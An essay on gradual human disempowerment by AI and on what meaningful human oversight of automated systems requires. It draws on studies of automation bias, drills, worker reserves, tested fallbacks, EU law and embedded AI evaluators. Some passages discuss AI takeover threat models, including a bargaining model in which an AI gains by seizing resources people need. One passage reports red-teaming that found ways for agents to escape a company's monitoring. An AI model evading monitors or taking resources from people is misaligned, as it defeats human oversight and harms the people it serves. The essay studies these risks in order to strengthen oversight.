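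This can change without any AI seizing power. A company hands decisions to AI because its competitors have, and a government does so because a rival country has. Obvious remedies may only move the problem elsewhere. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think people might at first be rich but without influence, and might later be unable to afford land or energy because AI systems outbid them. They consider this loss of influence effectively irreversible and think it could lead to human extinction.

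*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) turns part of this into a bargaining model. Roughly, people's bargaining position protects them only while an AI would lose more by fighting them and doing without them than it would gain by taking the resources they need. Suppose people need 10 units of resources. If the AI would lose 6 units by doing without people and 5 by fighting them, it does better to let them have the 10. If better robots cut the first loss from 6 to 2, the total loss is only 7, and the AI gains by taking the resources. The model makes the large assumption that the AI wants what people have, and its result doesn't depend on whether people understand the AI.

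### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The most detailed published criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that *all* people would lose power. If nobody earns wages, the income goes to the owners of the AI companies, and governments could tax it. The critic finds the story convincing only if a small group of people ends up with most of the power or if the AI is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its owners don't share. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of those disasters, and suggests that handing decisions to aligned AI might be wise, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

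One of the paper's authors replied in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that shares and taxes are worth something only while a state enforces them, so depending on them means relying even more on the state. Formal power can also remain after real control is lost. Britain still collects customs duties in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Culture is another problem, because whoever produces most of it influences what rich people want.

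Another commenter objected that kings hadn't lost their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered those executions. That makes the history look more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift. This is a good objection about how kings lost control, but the present king still has none.

In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one author remarked that he has little idea what the companies he owns shares in are doing. A critic agreed, but pointed out that companies mostly serve their shareholders anyway. This is the specialisation objection again, and it is largely right for shareholders. But they can sell their shares or sue, and most don't need to know how the company works to do either.

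Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and almost none that slows them down. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which Jedlička finds implausible given how people have reacted to earlier technologies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly predicts that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated some of this, arguing that the pressures on companies, states and culture reinforce one another, and that AI could help a government predict and stop protests. Jedlička's objection still seems strong for the near future, when workers can strike and soldiers can refuse orders, but it is weaker for a time when neither workers nor soldiers are needed.

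Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad. The aristocracy declined as industry grew, and few people regret it. But the aristocrats' descendants could vote and earn wages like anybody else, abilities that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose.

### Lost understanding or lost bargaining power

*Gradual Disempowerment* combines two kinds of loss that need different remedies.

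| Step in the argument | What people mainly lose | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most paid work | Bargaining power | A strike achieves nothing if nobody needs the strikers |
| States live on taxes from AI companies | Bargaining power | Governments have less reason to keep citizens productive or content |
| AI replaces soldiers and police | Bargaining power | Nobody is left to refuse an order |
| AI drafts and interprets laws | Understanding | Citizens can vote but can't tell what a law does |
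| Officials need AI to review AI's decisions | Understanding | The reviewer has no independent way to check |
| Markets become too fast and complex to follow | Understanding | Regulators don't know what to regulate |
| AI produces most culture | Both | People have less influence over culture, and AI shapes how they see the world |

The main argument is about bargaining power. A government that didn't need its citizens could ignore them even if they all understood the economy perfectly. Robodebt was a mild example, since it continued for years after recipients had worked out that the calculation was faulty. The FAA had the opposite problem with the 737 MAX, because it had the power to stop Boeing but didn't know that it should.

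Better understanding of automated systems wouldn't by itself prevent gradual disempowerment, and losing much of that understanding wouldn't necessarily cause it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that people delegate decisions all the time while keeping ways to change the rules, and that the danger to humanity comes from permanently losing those ways.

Understanding matters most while people still have bargaining power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the problem until later, since a gradual change gives people time to see what is happening and respond, with AI's help. That is reasonable if somebody does see it. AccComp had seven years to notice a gradual loss, but noticed only after it had got rid of the software. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking signs such as AI's share of GDP, the amount AI systems spend without supervision,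 and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. Governments could start collecting these figures now, before anyone settles whether the theory is right.

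## What meaningful oversight of background automation requires

Governments mostly try to keep control of automated decisions by requiring a person to check them. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) points out that this "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard in American policy, from the White House's national AI framework to state bills.

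In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be allowed to overrule the software, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that the policies assume people can spot a machine's mistakes, which most studies find people do badly. The policies also make the software look supervised, so an agency can adopt a faulty tool without having to defend it.

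When the software goes wrong, blame tends to fall on the official who approved its output, even though that person usually had no say in its design. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact to protect the rest.

Green would put the burden on the agency instead. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human checks work. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. Robodebt would have had trouble winning approval, since the department would have had to explain publicly why it was averaging people's income. But the public can review only what the agency discloses, and the Robodebt proposal left out the government lawyers' advice even when it went to cabinet.

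### How well people check AI

Experiments mostly support Green's first point. In a study by Green and Chen (2019), people judged defendants' case files with or without a computer's risk score. The score didn't make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in their decisions, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *BiasLab* (2026) describes a hiring study in which people chose equally among racial groups when working alone, but followed a biased AI's preferences up to 90% of the time.

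*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, which is when a human check ought to be most useful. Showing people the AI's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right, but by only 5 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, 61% of people still adopted its suggestion, and those who rejected it found the right answer only 29% of the time.

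In the most detailed of these experiments, reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent got two of the six right. Two had a defect that made the automatic tests fail, and two had a "silent" defect that the tests missed. The researchers had told the participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

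Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| Self-rated Python skill | People | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 17% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57% |

Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so programming seems to have been the skill that helped. People also averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair.

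A visible failure made people more alert, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are too small to trust the exact rates, but a reliable agent will complete hundreds of tasks correctly between failures.

In a more hopeful result, the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after the researchers showed them, halfway through, how their first three solutions had actually performed. Some of that improvement may be from practice with the software. Still, most people who approve an AI's work never find out which of their approvals were mistakes.

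People can also add a lot to oversight. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. The human caught 18%, 8% and 18% of the errors the team corrected, excluding the human's own. In one case the human noticed that the measurements fell on a 0.05 mm grid although the smallest step was set to 0.01 mm, and an agent then corrected the code. Someone who read only the agents' summaries would probably have missed the discrepancy.

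### Five requirements

Oversight is meaningful if the people doing it can change what a system does and have good grounds for doing so. An overseer therefore has to know what the system is doing (*information*), recognise when that is wrong (*competence*), reach her conclusion before it is too late (*time*), and have been given the power to act on it (*authority*). There also has to be another way of getting the work done (a *fallback*), because otherwise she can stop one kind of harm only by causing another.

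| What is missing | What happens | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The overseer approves something other than what is really there | The FAA and the more powerful MCAS |
| Competence | The evidence is in front of her and she doesn't see what it means | AccComp's accountants and their tax reports |
| Time | She approves without looking | The engineer with 200 requests a day |
| Authority | She knows it is wrong and it carries on | Carney's rulings on Robodebt |
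| Fallback | She knows it is wrong and daren't switch it off | The benefit offices in spring 2020 |

Meeting one requirement of oversight very well doesn't make up for falling short on another. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. The researchers designed a display that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final accuracy barely improved, probably because the better information didn't give them a better idea of what a correct answer looked like.

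Of the things reviewers need, time is the easiest for employers to take away. In remarks quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says that people who review automated account bans, such as Gmail's, have many cases and work to "a tight schedule". Reviewers can also quietly lose the authority to overrule the machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that overruling it must not damage the careers of reviewers whose employers count how many cases they close. It also says their training should include cases in which the machine is known to be wrong, which few training courses seem to do.

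### Drills and days without the machine

The most direct way to preserve competence is to make people do the work by hand now and then. Airlines must have their pilots practise this in simulators, and in 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars in case satellite navigation failed. A failure drill goes further because someone breaks the system on purpose and the staff have to cope. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, so that engineers learn to build services that survive the loss of a server and are at work to fix any that fail.

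In the invented network described earlier, automation handles 99% of faults and leaves each of the 50 operators one real fault every five years. If each operator also worked through two simulated faults a month, that would make 24 a year, slightly more than the 20 real faults each handled before automation. At two hours each, the drills would take 2,400 hours a year across all 50 operators, or about one and a half full-time jobs. The network's owner would use roughly 3% of its operators' time to keep them able to handle real faults.

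It is less clear whether simulated faults teach as much as real ones. In the experiment with the coding agent, attention faded after a single correct task, which suggests that a yearly drill will do very little to maintain it.

People who monitor automated systems need more frequent tests to stay attentive. Airport scanner software, for example, sometimes adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a harmless bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. Such tests are useful because people miss things more often when they are rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

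A company could do the same with an agent's requests for approval by planting fake harmful ones among them. The overworked engineer reviews 200 requests a day and sees a real harmful one every ten working days. If one request in every 50 were fake, she would see four fakes a day, and the company would know how many she caught. The fakes would have to be impossible to carry out even if she approved them. She would also need fewer requests, because nobody can examine 200 a day carefully.

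### A reserve of trained workers

Drills only help people who still have the job. *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (Price, 2026) examines occupations that may lose their workers before AI can replace them. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and a decade later that advice still looks premature. Even a wrong forecast can cause a shortage, because students who believe it won't spend years and thousands of dollars on the training, and employers who believe it will stop offering places.

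Price, who works at RAND, wants state and federal governments to pay to train people, preserve knowledge and maintain skills in essential occupations, and thinks of these programmes as a reserve force. The obvious model is the American military reserve, whose members traditionally train for one weekend a month and two weeks a year, or about 39 days. A hundred benefit programmers on this schedule would require 3,900 paid days a year, equivalent to about 17 full-time salaries, which is a small sum next to a $16.5 million modernisation contract.

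The evidence for keeping a reserve of programmers comes mostly from cases where not having one went badly. The COBOL volunteers of 2020 knew the language but not the programs, so a useful reserve would have to train on the actual system it might be called in to change. That would make it more expensive and less flexible, since New Jersey's reservists would be of limited use to Wisconsin.

*Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, proposes something similar under the name Strategic Human Capacity Reserve. The idea is at an early stage, and according to the paper, researchers first need to work out which threats the reserve is for, how to measure the skills, and what policies would maintain them. Overseers could have a reserve too. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* proposes a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of outside experts who already have security clearance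 and could be called on by the American government in a crisis.

### Fallbacks that somebody has tested

On 23 December 2015, hackers got into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The operators couldn't use their computers, so crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The companies still had people who could do this, but a more modern utility with better computers might not have.

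The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires a bank or insurer that buys computer services for a critical function to have a documented plan for leaving the supplier. The firm must identify alternatives, test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also test at least once a year how it would keep operating if its systems failed.

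The rule doesn't cover accounting firms, but AccComp shows how it could help. To write an exit plan, the managers would have had to list everything their fixed-asset software did, and might have found the "luxury feature" before they dropped it. The word "sufficiently" is the rule's weak point, because a firm can test its plan around a table, where everyone agrees that the other supplier would take over, without learning whether the staff could manage for a week. The other supplier may also run on the same AI model as the current one.

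Outside finance, the oversight of automation is mostly a matter of advice rather than binding rules. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the computers that run factories, power stations and waterworks. The agencies advise owners to keep people responsible for decisions and to build failsafes so that the plant can keep running safely when the AI fails. Because the guidance is not binding, a utility may save money for years by ignoring it.

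Pendleton and colleagues want American infrastructure operators to adopt AI under resilience practices like those that already exist for other risky technology. They point out that an AI failure at a bank may mean an unneeded fraud alert, while one in a control system may leave people without power or water. They address their recommendations to federal and state governments as well as companies. They argue mainly that utilities should add these measures while they are still installing AI, when doing so is fairly cheap, because reversing course may be prohibitively expensive once everything else depends on it. The experience of the benefit offices supports this, since they would have found it much easier to write down the reasons for their rules in 1983 than in 2020.

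An organisation could also put a price on the fallback before it automates. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a scoring system for this from the AI laboratory of the bank Santander. A role gets four scores between 0 and 1, for lost tacit knowledge, lost resilience, legal exposure and lost trust. A score of 0.70 or more on any of them keeps a person involved in some way. The resilience score is

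0.35 × recovery + 0.35 × new threats + 0.30 × dependence,

where the three terms measure how badly the organisation would cope without the automation, how poorly it would notice unfamiliar threats, and how many other systems rely on this one.

The researchers are right to try to include such losses in a decision normally based only on savings. But their own example shows how much the result depends on the weights, which they set by consensus within the laboratory. A loan-approval role with no manual fallback, poor detection of new threats and three dependent systems scores about 0.61, so it passes. In the paper's British example, such a role keeps a human supervisor because of its legal exposure.

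The system also warns when at least 80% of the working time in a process is automated, unless the law requires a human in one of the steps. Green's survey is a good reason not to make this exception. The required human may be approving everything without reading it, in which case the organisation has lost its fallback and gets no warning.

### Investigating failures

Aviation learned about frozen Pitot probes because France's BEA, an agency that doesn't build, fly or certify aircraft, spent three years finding out what had happened. Its American equivalent, the National Transportation Safety Board, has about 400 staff and can demand evidence. It can't make rules or punish anyone, which gives people somewhat less reason to lie to it and leaves it free to criticise the regulator.

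Software failures have received very little official investigation. The United States set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, which concluded in a 2024 report that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion into Exchange Online. The board had no power to demand evidence and relied on companies to cooperate. In January 2025 the government dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies.

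A permanent board with the legal power to demand Microsoft's records could have settled most of the argument about whether AI caused the company's outage in November 2026. Such records do contain trade secrets, and companies would object on those grounds, but aircraft makers have the same worry and investigators still publish useful reports.

Investigators also need to look at failures that ended well. Studying the 13 crews who lost their airspeed readings before flight 447 and landed safely could have shown that pilots weren't using the official procedure. Near misses are far more common than disasters, so examining them all would cost too much, but a board could examine a random sample, as a tax inspector does.

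### Asking people to explain the system

A *safety case* is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators rely on safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs. They are meant to make the operator work out why its system is safe, instead of ticking off rules that somebody else wrote.

Oversight can fail with fatal results, as it did when a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger because the people who prepared it assumed that a type that had flown for decades must be safe, and treated the work as paperwork.

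AI makes safety paperwork much easier to produce. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns that it can generate coherent safety documents without anyone understanding the system better. Bloomfield proposes testing for understanding directly, with two new documents. An *Understanding Basis* contains the argument that the people making a decision understand enough to make it, along with what would change their minds. In a *Personal Understanding Statement*, each participant sets out what they personally understand, so that others can challenge it.

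Requiring approvers to write out what a system would do if a part failed might reveal gaps in their knowledge, as the 737 MAX shows. Michael Teal, by his own account, approved the more powerful version of MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor. If he had been required to write half a page on what it would do if that sensor failed, he would have had to ask someone. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, writing out an explanation made people less overconfident, which also supports Bloomfield's view.

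A statement like this is cheap compared with a simulator and takes each senior person a few hours. But Bloomfield calls the method work in progress, and nobody has yet shown that it leads to better decisions. An AI could also write the statement, so the challenge would have to happen face to face, with questions the person hasn't seen, much like a doctoral examination.

### What European law requires

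The EU has gone furthest in making oversight a legal duty. Since May 2018, Article 22 of its data protection law, the GDPR, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. In the first two cases, people can still demand human review, give their side and contest the decision.

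The word "solely" encourages what Green describes, because a company can avoid the rule by adding a clerk who clicks "approve". The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed this loophole. In December 2023 it ruled that a credit score can be the automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it, even if a bank employee formally refuses the loan. In February 2025 it ruled that the person affected is entitled to an explanation, in terms she can follow, of how the system actually used her data, and that giving her a formula isn't enough.

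The EU's 2024 AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit, public benefits and the safety of critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

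That covers three of the five requirements fairly well. The Act does not specify how much time an overseer must have for each decision. It requires a way to stop the system, but doesn't clearly require anybody to keep another way to do the work. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues knew the tests were incomplete and still missed most of the silent defects.

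Enforcement may also be difficult. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) uses the example of an overseer who checks an AI's hiring recommendations. The maker may have built in one statistical definition of fairness, but European discrimination law depends on context and on judges, so the overseer has to consider more than the maker's measure. If nobody can say what the right decision was, a court will struggle to establish that she relied too heavily on the AI.

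Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. It doesn't cover AI used in critical infrastructure. The exclusion is understandable because a system that balances the grid rarely makes decisions about particular people. But if an AI repeatedly selected the same household to be disconnected during shortages, that household couldn't use this right to find out why.

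The Act's oversight duties were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. On that timetable the duties are still a year away, so no one has yet seen whether Article 14 works in practice.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

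The companies that build the leading models have recently given outsiders inside access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would get nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

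OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Outsiders with access can find gaps in a company's oversight of its systems. For METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), two researchers spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring, and learned that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all of those runs for its most capable models.

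These evaluators are more independent than the Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the FAA, since another organisation employs them. They have information, competence and probably enough time, but they lack authority. A bank examiner can call on a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR can only publish a critical report and hope that someone acts on it. The arrangements are also voluntary, so an evaluator who wants them to continue has some reason to be tactful.

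Model evaluators such as METR cover only part of the problem. They can judge whether a model is likely to misbehave, but someone has to examine a water company that uses the model to learn whether the company could still run its pumps without it.

### When practice is a waste

Keeping people in practice costs money and may also lead to deaths. If a machine does a job better than a person, every case a person handles for practice is handled less well. Drills can also be dangerous. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986 during a test of whether its slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps in a blackout. These risks are a serious objection to keeping people in practice, and calculation can settle part of it.

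Suppose an office decides 10,000 cases a year. The machine gets 1% wrong, people in practice get 3% wrong, and people out of practice get 20% wrong. If staff do 5% of the cases by hand to stay in practice, they decide 500 cases and make ten more mistakes than the machine would have. If the machine is down for a week each year, staff have to decide about 190 cases, and being in practice prevents about 32 mistakes, so the manual work reduces mistakes overall. If the machine is down for only a day, being in practice prevents about five mistakes, fewer than the ten the manual work adds.

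The ten extra mistakes are mostly avoidable, though. Staff can decide those 500 cases by hand without seeing the machine's answers, then compare their answers with the machine's. The office can send out the machine's answer unless the comparison turns up an error in it. The public gets the better decision, the staff get practice, and the office gets an independent check on the machine. This takes only the staff's time, and it works for tax reports and benefit claims. It works less well for colonoscopies, because patients won't want to have the procedure twice, but doctors could practise on recordings.

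People working without AI can also find errors that the machine misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on America's food benefits. In the base case, AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and reviewers correct 80% of those, so 64% of detectable errors get fixed. The simulation then varies each rate in turn and counts how many jurisdictions reach a target for payment errors.

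| What changes | Reviewers check only what AI flags | They also do ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Either rate is 100% | 21 | 27 |

Ordinary reviews help most when the AI or its reviewers are weak, because they catch errors in cases the AI never flagged. This result depends partly on the assumption that people can find such errors, which they would no longer be able to do after ten years of checking only flagged cases.

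The objection is correct in some cases. When lightning strikes a power line, automatic switches have to disconnect it within a fraction of a second, which even a trained person could not do. The fallback has to be a second machine, and people should practise finding out why both failed. Practising a task by hand is also pointless if the work can wait until the machine is repaired, or if nobody will ever need the skill again, as with logarithm tables. Sharma and Pursiainen propose matching the kind of oversight to a task's complexity, its risk and the severity of a failure, which is sensible as long as somebody reassesses the choice when the machine's role grows.

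The objection is weakest for the skills people need to judge a machine's work, rather than to replace it. A doctor may never again need to find growths as well as the AI does, but someone at the hospital has to be able to tell when the AI starts missing them. That takes fewer people than doing all the work by hand, so a hospital could reasonably keep five doctors in practice instead of fifty. It would need to choose the five before the others forgot how to find growths, because afterward it might have nobody left to train them.
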